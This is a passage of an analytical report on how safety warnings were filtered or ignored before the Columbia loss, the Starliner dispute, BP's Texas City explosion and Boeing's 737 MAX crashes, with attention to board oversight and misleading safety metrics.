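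An hour later McCormack summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team without showing the slides. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but that the analysis showed no danger of a burn-through. Ham repeated the conclusion, and McCormack agreed that any damage would only mean repairs after landing. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

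Rocha noticed part of the problem and wrote on January 26 that Ham had probably come away thinking the analysis was complete, when one serious case remained open. McCormack corrected that impression the next day, but by then the team had finished the last case and again found no danger. Rocha accepted the result, as did several other engineers when a manager at Johnson called them in on January 27 and asked whether they agreed.

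Ham had therefore received an accurate report of the specialists' conclusion. She had not heard how little evidence supported it, or that most of the structural engineers at Johnson still wanted pictures. Her information was filtered, but a complete report would have reached the same conclusion, as with Mulloy's 18 pages on the O-rings. The full report might still have changed her decision, because even a manager who did not understand Crater could be troubled that her engineers were applying it to something 640 times too big.

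Another warning never reached her team. Robert Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, worried that heat might burst the tires, and he simulated landings with two of them flat. He sent his favorable results to a wide group at Johnson but shared the worst ones only with his own managers and a few engineers.

### Could NASA have saved the crew?

On January 21 Ham told the Mission Management Team that there was "not much we can do about it", and Schomburg said the same about severe tile damage. They had some grounds for this, because NASA had no proven way to repair a wing in orbit. On January 23 the Debris Assessment Team's engineers also noted that no other re-entry path would substantially reduce the heating on the wing.

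After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had known about the damage. NASA studied two plans.

Under the repair plan, spacewalking astronauts would have filled a six-inch hole with metal tools and scraps from the cabin and sealed them in with a bag of water that would freeze. The crew would have bailed out before landing. NASA rated this plan "high risk" because it could not verify that the patch would survive re-entry.

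The rescue plan was more promising. Another shuttle, Atlantis, was already being prepared for launch on March 1. With crews working around the clock, NASA could have had it ready by February 10 without skipping any necessary tests. By conserving supplies, Columbia's crew could have made the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air last until February 15, which left five days for Atlantis to reach them. The investigators called the plan "challenging but feasible", though it required problem-free preparation and a flawless countdown. NASA would also have had to risk a second crew on a shuttle with the same foam problem.

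The rescue plan depended on managers knowing for certain, before the seventh day of the flight, that the damage was potentially catastrophic. Ham stopped the requests on the seventh day, January 22. If the study is right, a rescue may already have been impossible by then, and the more serious failures came earlier, when Page's request went five days without action and Rocha's question about an inspection went unanswered. In NASA's scenario, the pictures were inconclusive, and a spacewalk on the fifth day revealed the hole.

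The managers' view that nothing could be done was therefore more reasonable than it sounds, but they had assumed it without studying the options, and they used the assumption as a reason not to look. NASA's planners had the advantage of knowing what had happened to Columbia, but they only needed to be asked to study the options.

### Why the reforms after Challenger did not help

The Rogers Commission had wanted a safety office independent of the shuttle program, with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. Each space center kept its own safety staff, who got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. In 1990 government auditors concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organization. NASA did not centralize safety funding then or later.

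In 1996 NASA began moving much of the shuttle's safety work to United Space Alliance. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress set up after a 1967 fire killed three astronauts, reviewed the change that November and found no unacceptable risk. In 1999 another review team warned that managers were using past success to justify greater risk and that concerns did not flow up from the shop floor. In 2002 a task force found that NASA had no truly independent safety function with authority to stop a critical part of a mission.

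The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw these reviews as evidence that NASA had changed its organization chart but kept the habits and pressures behind the Challenger accident. The Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam. It warned that replacing the managers involved would not solve the problem, and it wanted an independent function with the power to halt launch preparations or to intervene when something went wrong after launch.

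Making safety staff formally independent would probably not have been enough on Columbia's flight. Safety staff attended both teams' meetings but said little, and a safety engineer who worked on the damage analysis agreed with its result. O'Connor ranked high enough to press for pictures but chose to defer. The case for an independent authority is stronger if its engineers do their own analysis and the program has to satisfy them that a flight is safe, because that would put the burden of proof back on the program, where NASA's rules had placed it.

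### Starliner, 2024

NASA faced a similar decision in 2024. That June, Boeing's Starliner capsule took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule briefly lost full control. Four of the thrusters recovered, and it docked. NASA and Boeing then argued over whether the astronauts should come home in it. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

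NASA's advisers at first saw little wrong with how it had treated dissent. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) called open retaliation for raising a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely", and the panel had heard no evidence of any. But it warned that subtler norms can keep people from speaking up. The panel also commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*.

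A later investigation, which NASA commissioned and published in February 2026, was much harsher. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. The Space Review's *We failed them* recounts that some interviewees thought strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew program were lobbying for the Starliner capsule when they presented data, and this discouraged dissent. One compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the finding that staff saw the program's leaders as "dismissive of dissenting views", and that NASA teams outside the program felt excluded from critical decisions.

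These recollections of a bitter dispute describe how people felt about the meetings more than what any decision-maker failed to hear. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) blamed senior leaders for not stepping in to refocus the teams on safety. He was NASA's new administrator and was judging events under his predecessor, but he accepted that much of the responsibility lay with the agency, not Boeing.

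The objections evidently reached the people in charge, since NASA chose not to bring the astronauts home on Starliner. Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's descent, which left no backup, and the investigators concluded that losing one more would have killed a crew. The doubters were probably helped by the fact that the astronauts could wait safely on the station for another ride home, an option Ham and her colleagues thought they did not have.

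The advisory panel had also become more critical of NASA by December 2025. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the panel, said that NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call while Starliner was still in orbit. Gizmodo reported that because NASA did not, it was unclear for a long time who was responsible for the risk and who had the authority to decide. In February 2026, NASA reported that the panel had recommended declaring such events promptly. Twenty-three years after the loss of Columbia, the panel also listed technical authority (the power of engineers outside a program to rule on its technical standards) among the agency's biggest challenges.

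## BP before the Texas City refinery explosion, 2005

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that made high-octane components for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower without draining any out. The gauge showed a level of about eight feet when the liquid had reached 158 feet. The liquid spilled over the top into a pipe, forced open the tower's relief valves and filled a drum whose stack vented straight into the air. The liquid then shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All of the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

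The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) draws on interviews with 370 people and more than 30,000 documents. At the CSB's urging, BP set up and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel studied how BP managed safety at its five American refineries, and its charter barred it from assigning blame.

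BP's executives in London had heard for almost three years that the Texas City refinery as a whole was in bad condition. They probably knew nothing about the tower, just as NASA's senior managers had missed particular facts about a joint or a wing.

### What stayed at the refinery

In the five years before the accident, the tower overfilled past the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records for it. Flammable material had also escaped from the stack in eight earlier incidents, three of which are not in any BP database. People at the refinery had grown used to high levels in the tower, much as NASA had grown used to burned O-rings.

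In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns escaping gas safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. Federal inspectors had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, but withdrew the citation in a settlement with Amoco, which then owned the site.

### What reached London

BP took over the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. That year John Browne, BP's chief executive, set a target of cutting business units' cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001. The executive in charge of refining and marketing told colleagues that this was more an order than a loose target. One refinery manager thought the cut unsafe and refused to make all of it. Texas City cut its costs by nearly 25 percent, partly by reducing maintenance and inspection staff, training courses, fire drills and safety meetings.

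In 2002 a new director took charge of BP's sites in the Texas City area and found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline". The director consulted managers in London and ordered a study, which went to executives there that August. It described more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years, many overdue inspections and "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". BP's vice president for refining then asked how the site had got into such a poor state. A second study, finished on October 28, attributed its condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending under Amoco and then BP, including a 41 percent drop between 1992 and 1999. Eleven days before that study was finished, the vice president had told refinery managers that refining was in financial "crisis mode".

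The first study left out information that executives needed. It identified problems throughout the refinery but proposed spending $235 million mostly on infrastructure, such as storage tanks, docks and utilities. It proposed no specific sum for the process units, where the worst accidents of the next three years happened. The refinery's managers set similar priorities when they planned repairs.

More warnings followed:

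| Date | Warning | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | Auditors called the condition of the refinery's equipment poor and found overdue safety work | The site's director and, by early 2004, BP's internal auditors in London |
| March 2004 | The London auditors reviewed 35 audits from across BP and found that units tolerated rule-breaking and did not understand their major hazards | John Manzoni, the head of refining and marketing |
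| September 2004 | A presentation on process safety listed Texas City as high risk | BP's refining leaders |
| October 2004 | The refinery's manager described the year's fatal accidents and showed pictures of the dead | Manzoni and the senior executive team |
| February 2005 | Refinery managers presented a survey of the site's safety culture, the three deaths of 2004 and the latest budget cuts | Mike Hoffman, the group vice president for refining, and the vice president for North America |

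Telos, a consulting firm, conducted the survey after the refinery's manager hired it to find the "brutal facts". It surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers told the consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a disaster. On February 20 the refinery's own safety manager wrote in an email, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening." The site's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, listed as a key risk that Texas City would kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

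The refinery's managers also disputed their budget. In late 2004 BP's refining leaders asked for another 25 percent cut in 2005. The refinery's manager told them the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. In February 2005 the managers asked Hoffman to restore a further $41 million, but not until the 2006 budget.

But the managers' explanation of the problem was sometimes misleading. Two of the three major accidents in 2004 were failures of process safety. In one, a burst pipe caused a $30 million fire, and in the other, scalding water and steam killed two workers who were opening a pipe. In the third accident, a contractor fell to his death inside a tower. Yet in the October presentation, the refinery's managers mostly blamed workers for taking risks and ignoring rules, and they proposed more training and discipline. Manzoni and his colleagues therefore heard that people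 were dying at Texas City, but the explanation they were given did not require them to spend much on equipment.

They also had data from an outside benchmarking firm showing that the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar refineries did, and its maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004. An executive could reasonably have suspected that Texas City was spending badly rather than too little. But the CSB found that much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, which are to be expected after years of neglected maintenance. The refinery also made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery, so the company could have afforded repairs.

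The CSB concluded that cost-cutting by BP's top executives had damaged process safety. Two days after the CSB published its findings, Frank Bowman, who had served on the Baker Panel, told Congress that the panel did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects (Bowman, 2007, *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*). These statements are compatible, because a budget cut can make a refinery more dangerous even if nobody intends it to.

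### Why a good injury rate was reassuring

BP's executives mostly judged safety by the recordable injury rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses each year per 100 full-time employees. Most of these injuries and illnesses are minor. The bonus plan at Texas City gave cost targets 50% of the weight and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the plan's only safety measure.

A refinery can reduce its injury rate by getting people to wear seat belts and hold handrails, but these habits don't fix a corroded pipe or a broken gauge. Explosions are also so rare that in most years they add nothing to the rate. The injury rate therefore indicates how well a company controls everyday hazards, but it is a very poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

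At Texas City, personal safety improved while process safety got worse. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told Manzoni that their injury rate was the "best ever". Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 a year to 607, and the share of process safety tasks completed fell from 95 percent to 79 percent. The refinery's process safety manager pointed out that BP had dropped this completion measure from the bonus formula in 2003.

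BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. This is the clearest evidence that the injury rate affected an executive decision. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

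In 2000, BP's complex at Grangemouth, Scotland, had a power failure, a ruptured steam main and a large fire within two weeks. Nobody was seriously hurt, which British regulators attributed to luck. In 2004, three BP engineers, one of them the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the incidents. They warned that counting days away from work was not a good measure of process safety, and recommended indicators designed for major hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that several BP managers, including senior leaders, knew little about the lessons from Grangemouth.

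### Why quiet years prove little

If BP's executives had counted only major accidents, not injuries, they would have been measuring the right thing, but major accidents are so rare that they would still have learned little from the count.

A refinery that has a major accident once in 20 years on average, at random times, has a chance of e^(−5/20), or about 78 percent, of going five years without one. If neglect doubles the risk, to once in 10 years, the chance falls to e^(−5/10), or about 61 percent, so even the neglected refinery will probably have no major accident in that time.

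Five quiet years should therefore do little to reassure a director who initially thinks the refinery is equally likely to be the safer or the more dangerous kind. They raise the probability that it is the safer kind only from 50 to 56 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 59 quiet years, and by then most of the equipment would be different.

Texas City's record was not even quiet. Twenty-three workers had died there in the 30 years before the explosion, three of them in 2004.

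One way around the problem is to count more frequent problems that tend to precede an explosion. Safety specialists use leading indicators, which measure whether precautions are working, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection, and lagging indicators, which count failures that have already happened, such as leaks. A rise from 399 leaks to 607 is far too large to be chance, so Texas City's own data already contained a useful warning.

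BP did report some frequent events to its directors. In its report for 2003, management told a board committee that major incidents involving the integrity of equipment had fallen from 63 to 37 across the company, and that near-serious ones had fallen from 477 to 402. The Baker Panel objected that process accidents are too infrequent for yearly comparisons to mean much. That is a good objection to counting explosions, but it is weaker for these incidents because a drop from 63 to 37 would rarely happen by chance alone. But the figures covered all of BP's businesses, so they could improve while one refinery got worse, and they would also fall if employees reported less. Another key risk listed in Texas City's safety plan was that people were not reporting every incident, for fear of the consequences.

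### What the chief executive and the board knew

BP's rules required each refinery to send an annual safety report to the chief executive. In practice, the refineries sent them to the refining vice president's staff, who combined them. Managers in refining and marketing then summarized the result for the chief executive, and a further summary went to the board's Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee. By the time the figures reached Manzoni's division, they no longer showed each refinery separately.

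The CSB found that a 2004 report to the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety and left out the three major accidents at Texas City that year. However, at least some directors had learned of one of these accidents, a fire in early 2004, and of management's view that it was part of a wider problem. The Baker Panel reproduced part of the committee's report for 2003, in which management used the fire as an example of long-standing failures in process safety. The CSB's conclusion that the reports to executives and the board had not mentioned the three accidents is therefore not quite right.

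The same committee had heard about process safety every year since 2000. Management told it about Grangemouth, about an outage at Texas City in 2001, and about units that did not follow BP's own standards, and each time described what it was doing about the problem. In the report for 2002, management promised to monitor overdue inspections and leaks, but none of the later reports to the committee gave figures for either. A director who followed up on that promise might have learned that leaks at Texas City were rising. The CSB noted that no director had a background in process safety or refinery operations, which may be why nobody followed up.

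The Baker Panel found that executives either did not receive information about problems at particular refineries or "did not effectively respond" to it. It judged the board more gently. The directors had not made sure that management had an effective system for process safety, but the panel measured them against best practice and did not suggest that they had broken the law. In March 2007 the CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said that the board as well as executives "either did not get, or failed to respond to" safety audits and information about risk, according to Claims Journal.

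The two halves of this formula call for different remedies. If the executives did not get the information, BP needed better reporting. If they got it and did little, BP needed leaders who understood process safety and whose pay depended on it, because better reporting would only have sent more warnings to people who were already failing to act on them. The formula also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because each executive or director can claim that they did not know.

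The Baker Panel could not easily have been more precise. It did not deal directly with the board as a body and saw only parts of the committee's minutes. It interviewed Browne and Manzoni, but not under oath and with BP's lawyers present.

The CSB's evidence shows that Manzoni and the vice presidents for refining had received many of the warnings, so in their case the main failure was in how they responded. The committee had heard about process safety problems only in general terms, without the details of each refinery and alongside improving totals. How much Browne knew is less clear. When the report came out, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) quoted Merritt as saying that the audits and studies had gone to executives in London and "at least one member of the executive board". BP's board included executives as well as outside directors, so this does not show that the outside directors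 had seen the audits and studies.

### The remedies, and BP's later accidents

The CSB called on BP to add a director with expertise in process safety to its board and to improve its incident reporting. The Baker Panel wanted the board to hire an independent monitor who would report to it annually on BP's progress for at least five years. Both wanted leading and lagging indicators of process safety. BP had by then set up a board to oversee its American operations and a system for keeping its main board better informed, according to Claims Journal.

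These remedies address different parts of the problem. A monitor gives directors a source of information that managers do not control. An expert director is more useful when information reaches the board but nobody there understands it, as seems to have happened with the committee's reports. New indicators could help in both cases, but managers can manipulate them. The CSB found that people at Texas City often checked off safety tasks they had not done, and that the refinery's computer system let them close a repair order without making the repair. If BP had paid bonuses for completed process safety tasks, some of the reported improvement would probably have been false.

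BP was slow to change its habits. In the safety report for 2005, management told the board's committee that, excluding the Texas City explosion, BP's performance had continued to improve. Excluding the explosion is hard to defend, since process safety exists to prevent such events.

In April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed 11 workers on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Managers from BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, were aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The blowout suggests that BP had not applied the lesson about injury rates to its drilling business, even though its top executives and directors were responsible for both drilling and refining. It is not a fair test of the monitor, whose job was to watch the American refineries. Bowman joined BP's board that November.

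The 2022 fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, is a better test, because Toledo was one of the five refineries the Baker Panel had examined. The panel had found poor communication there between managers and workers, and a rising number of leaks between 2002 and 2004. On September 20, 2022, after a day of malfunctions, naphtha, a flammable liquid, filled a vessel that normally held only gas. Operators had faced 3,712 alarms in about 12 hours. Two employees, brothers, drained the vessel onto the ground, possibly believing it held mostly water. The vapor caught fire and killed them both.

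It was the largest fatal accident at a refinery that BP operated in the United States since Texas City. The gap of seventeen and a half years between the two is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. If such accidents happened an average of once every 20 years across BP's American refineries, there would be a 42 percent chance of a gap of at least seventeen and a half years. At twice that rate, the chance would still be 17 percent. BP also had fewer American refineries to run by then, having sold Texas City in 2013.

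Naphtha had started to fill the same vessel in 2019. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) found that the refinery's investigators had recognized the warning signs of a catastrophe but had proposed no action to keep naphtha out of the vessel. An expert director in London would probably never have heard of the incident, and the Baker Panel's proposed five-year monitoring period would have ended long before. An indicator of overdue safety work would not have helped either, because nobody had listed the work as due.

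## Boeing's board and the 737 MAX, 2011 to 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 went into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, thirteen minutes after taking off from Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. On both flights, software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading.

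According to shareholders who sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, the directors received no regular reports on the safety of its airplanes. BP's directors had at least heard about process safety every year, though only in general terms. In September 2021, a Delaware judge ruled that most of the case against Boeing's directors could go ahead (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*), and it settled before trial. As in the Blue Bell case, the ruling takes the shareholders' allegations as true, so its account of the board is essentially theirs, though they drew much of it from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

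### How MCAS worked

In 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing could respond by designing a new airplane, which might take ten years, or by putting bigger engines on its existing 737, which would take six. It chose the bigger engines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, would then have to examine only the changes, and airlines might avoid costly simulator training for their pilots.

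The bigger engines had to sit in a different place on the wings, which made the nose tend to rise. Aerodynamic fixes did not work, so Boeing used software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. In the first design, MCAS acted only if the plane had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air) and a high G-force. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing changed MCAS to work at low speeds as well, and a high angle of attack alone became enough to activate it.

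Sensors on the outside of the plane measure this angle, and ice, lightning or a bird can make them give false readings. The FAA received more than 200 reports of failed sensors between 2004 and 2019. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) called contrary to long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. One bad sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down again and again while the pilots tried to raise it.

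People at Boeing had noticed parts of this problem:

- In 2013 engineers proposed a feature from another Boeing plane that could detect a false reading. Managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training.
- In late 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- Boeing's safety analyses found that an MCAS failure could be "catastrophic" if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. They assumed that pilots would respond within four.
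- In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot texted a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator, and added, "so basically I lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He still asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training, on the grounds that it operated outside normal flight.

The FAA left MCAS out, and the manuals for pilots had no substantive description of it either. In August 2017 Boeing learned that an alert for faulty sensors did not work on most of the MAX planes it was delivering, but it did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The alert did not work on either of the planes that crashed.

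### What the board monitored

Boeing's board had five committees: audit, finance, compensation, special programs, and governance and nominations. None was responsible for airplane safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee oversaw risk, which in practice mostly meant financial risk. When it discussed the MAX, it considered whether Boeing had enough cash, capital and suppliers to build the plane quickly. The shareholders alleged that the committee never discussed the MAX's safety before regulators grounded the plane in 2019.

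The audit committee also oversaw a yearly process called Enterprise Risk Visibility. Business units across Boeing reported their main risks, the committee reviewed the biggest ones, and the full board then reviewed how managers were handling them. The process could have brought almost any danger to the directors' attention, but the risks that reached them were mainly about production and money.

Engineers could take safety concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but it had no link to the board of directors. Middle managers, such as the chief pilot and the chief project engineer, handled the concerns it received. No committee of directors reviewed whistleblower complaints about product safety.

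The directors did hear presentations about "safety", but these covered a workplace program called "Go for Zero" and its injury statistics. These statistics were even less relevant at Boeing than at BP, because they covered the company's own workers, while MCAS endangered passengers and crew.

The directors' lawyers argued that the board had overseen safety in other ways. They pointed to slides that called safety an "enduring value", factory visits, and updates on the FAA's certification of the MAX. They also said that managers brought safety issues to the board whenever they thought it necessary. Zurn asked where the board had told managers to do this, and the directors' lawyer could not point to anything in writing. Relying on managers to decide what the board hears works badly when they are wrong about which risks matter, as Marshall's managers were in 1986.

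Relying on the FAA was more reasonable, since regulators are supposed to be independent of the company. However, the FAA depended on Boeing for much of what it knew about MCAS. In its 2014 safety assessment, Boeing had not considered that MCAS might act repeatedly, and it did not update the assessment after the 2016 change. The directors could therefore infer much less from the FAA's approval than they probably assumed.

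The board was not well placed to notice the gap either. The shareholders said many of its seats had gone to political insiders and people with financial backgrounds. John Briggs, a director who retired in 2011, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, had also chaired the board since March 2016. Paul Kruse held both roles at Blue Bell. Boeing's other directors depended on Muilenburg for both information and the agenda.

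### Before the first crash

The board approved the MAX in August 2011. Three people who attended the meeting said no director asked whether bigger engines would affect safety. The directors asked about engine options, staff, the schedule and the penalties in customers' contracts. A question about safety probably would not have revealed MCAS, which Boeing adopted only after other solutions failed. But the board also gave James McNerney, then the chief executive, full authority to settle the final specifications and build the plane without coming back for approval. The directors gave up an obvious opportunity to ask about safety later, when they could have learned more.

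By 2018 the MAX was the fastest-selling airplane in Boeing's history, and the factory in Renton, Washington, could not keep up. The board's target was 57 planes a month, but Boeing delivered about 39 a month in July and August. That summer a longtime manager at Renton wrote to the head of the 737 program that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane. When they met, he said the military had shut down operations over lesser safety problems. The program head replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. The Renton manager retired soon after.

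In July 2018 Boeing's test department also wrote to senior executives about "considerable pressure" from the production schedule. It warned that safety margins were eroding because its production pilots had less experience than before. The director of employee relations forwarded the letter to Greg Hyslop, Boeing's chief engineer, but described it as mainly a request for better pay and benefits. This is an unusually clear case of filtered reporting, because the letter reached a top executive with a misleading summary.

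Neither warning reached the board. Both were about the pressure to build planes quickly, and nothing in the ruling suggests that either mentioned MCAS. A director who had read them might have asked Boeing to slow production, but would still not have known about the single sensor. At the hearing before Zurn, the directors' lawyer said that nothing in the record suggested anyone had briefed the board on MCAS before the Lion Air crash, and the two sides agreed on this.

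### Between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the directors no longer depended on a reporting system to learn that something might be wrong with the plane. Newspapers and the FAA were describing the problem in public, and Muilenburg was telling the directors not to worry:

| Date in 2018 | In public | From Muilenburg to the directors |
|---|---|---|
| November 5 | An Indonesian investigator said that the plane's airspeed indicator had been damaged during its last four flights | His first message about the crash, a half-page email, passed this on and said the MAX fleet was safe |
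| November 7 | The FAA warned that a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly, and ordered changes to the flight manuals | No message that day |
| November 12–13 | *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airline managers or pilots about the new system | A memo called the article "categorically false" and blamed Lion Air's crew |
| November 18 | *The New York Times* described the part MCAS had played in the crash | A letter complained of media speculation and again suggested that the plane was safe |

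Some directors reacted to the news. Kenneth Duberstein wrote to Muilenburg about the "terrible" press and the effect on deliveries. Arthur Collins sent him a summary of the *Journal* article and said he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board about it. David Calhoun, the lead director, advised Muilenburg to contact the board. But Collins and Calhoun were relying on the chief executive to judge an accusation against his own company, and the ruling describes no director who questioned his answer.

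On November 21 Muilenburg invited the directors to a call on November 23, the day after Thanksgiving, and told them to consider it "optional". The call was the board's first meeting since the crash, and no minutes of it exist. The best evidence of what he said is a set of talking points. The directors' lawyers gave them to the court, and the shareholders' lawyer dismissed them as a draft. The talking points explained MCAS, described a software update that Boeing was preparing as a "further safety enhancement", and said that the acting head of the FAA considered the MAX safe.

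If Muilenburg followed them, any director who joined the call heard about MCAS 25 days after the crash. Zurn treated the call as a sign of neglect because it was optional. The *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* (2021), filed three days after the ruling, described it as a special board meeting devoted solely to the accident. These descriptions are compatible, and neither shows how closely the directors questioned what they heard.

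One of Muilenburg's claims, according to the talking points, was that the pilots' operations manual referred to "the function performed by MCAS". A director could easily have checked this by asking to see the page. The ruling describes the manual as containing nothing substantive about MCAS.

The directors apparently did not hear the most useful figure, the FAA's estimate soon after the Lion Air crash that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years, on average, if Boeing did not change the software. Boeing's own analysis supported this estimate. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the 132 days (0.36 years) between the two accidents was roughly 11 to 17 percent (1 − e^(−0.36/3) to 1 − e^(−0.36/2)).

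Unlike NASA's senior managers before the Challenger launch, who had no estimate of which part was most likely to fail, Boeing had an estimate that someone without an engineering degree could understand. According to the ruling, managers did not brief the board on it. If they had, the directors might still have let the planes fly, as the FAA did while Boeing worked on the update, but they would have known how large the risk was.

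The board next met on December 16 and 17. Its agenda allotted five minutes to eight "watch items", one of which was supply problems affecting MAX deliveries. It allotted another five minutes to a four-page legal memo that covered the Lion Air crash among other matters, and ten minutes to compliance risks. A presentation for the private session also listed the crash as a "hot topic". The directors may have talked for longer than the agenda allotted, and the legal memo is completely blacked out in the copy that Boeing gave the shareholders. Zurn could reasonably infer that the crash was a minor item at the meeting, but had weaker grounds for inferring that nobody discussed the plane's safety.

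In his January report, Muilenburg gave the crash one paragraph and wrote that Boeing was exploring "potential" improvements to the software. His February report did not mention the crash but noted that Boeing's stock had closed at a record high. By then federal prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation into whether Boeing had defrauded the FAA. Muilenburg and the general counsel, Michael Luttig, learned of the technical pilot's texts early that year. The ruling does not mention either of them telling the other directors.

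At its meeting on February 24 and 25, the board decided to delay any investigation of its own until regulators had finished theirs, or until the directors thought one appropriate. A summary of a legal update from Luttig records the decision. The directors may have had ordinary reasons to wait, such as following legal advice or avoiding interference with the official investigations, or they may have preferred not to know what they would find. But a company can investigate whether its planes are safe to fly without first settling who was to blame for a crash. The planes were still carrying passengers, and the second crash came 13 days after the meeting.

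### After the second crash

On March 12, two days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Muilenburg told the directors that foreign regulators' decisions to ground the MAX were driven by "public/political pressure, not by any new facts". One director praised his "strong leadership". The FAA grounded the plane the next day.

According to Zurn's ruling, the directors held a call about grounding the fleet only after the FAA had acted. According to the motion for clarification, they met that morning and recommended the grounding themselves. In both accounts, they had waited until after a second crash.

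That evening, three days after 157 people had died on one of the company's planes, chief executive Muilenburg included safety figures in his monthly report to the board for the first time. The figures were for lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses, which measure workplace safety. The same kind of figures had reassured BP before the Texas City explosion.

On March 15 Collins proposed that the board spend an entire meeting on quality. He and Calhoun had both been directors of Medtronic, a medical device company, where Collins had begun every board meeting with product safety, before finances. Boeing's board created its first committee on airplane safety on April 4. At the end of April, the board spent about two and a quarter hours on the MAX and closely examined MCAS for the first time. The vice presidents for engineering and for safety in Boeing's commercial division also spoke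 to the directors for the first time that month.

On May 6 the new committee asked for information about the cause of the crashes. It held 18 fact-finding sessions, but at more than half of them its chairman, Edmund Giambastiani, was the only director present. In June he proposed sending the Safety Review Board's reports to the audit committee and then to the full board. In August the directors replaced the temporary committee with a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee.

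Muilenburg eventually said that Boeing would have grounded the fleet after the first accident if it had known "what we know now". Boeing may have learned some of those facts later, but it had known about the single sensor for years and had the risk estimate within weeks of the crash. The board removed Muilenburg in December 2019 and named Calhoun chief executive.

### Why the suit went forward

Zurn found that the shareholders had made a sufficient case under both branches of the Caremark duty, a missing reporting system and an ignored red flag:

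1. Before the Lion Air crash, the board made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring airplane safety. It had no responsible committee, no regular discussions and no rule requiring managers to report to it. Zurn found the allegations "remarkably similar" to those against Blue Bell's directors.
2. Between the crashes, the board treated the Lion Air crash as a problem of publicity and legal risk, and did not investigate whether the plane was safe.

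The shareholders had originally claimed that the directors also ignored red flags before the first crash. In 2015, for example, Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $12 million over quality control and other violations. At the hearing, the shareholders' lawyer dropped this claim and presented such events as evidence that the board needed a better reporting system. That was probably wise, since the directors could have learned from earlier violations that Boeing's safety compliance was poor, but not that the MAX had a dangerous flaw.

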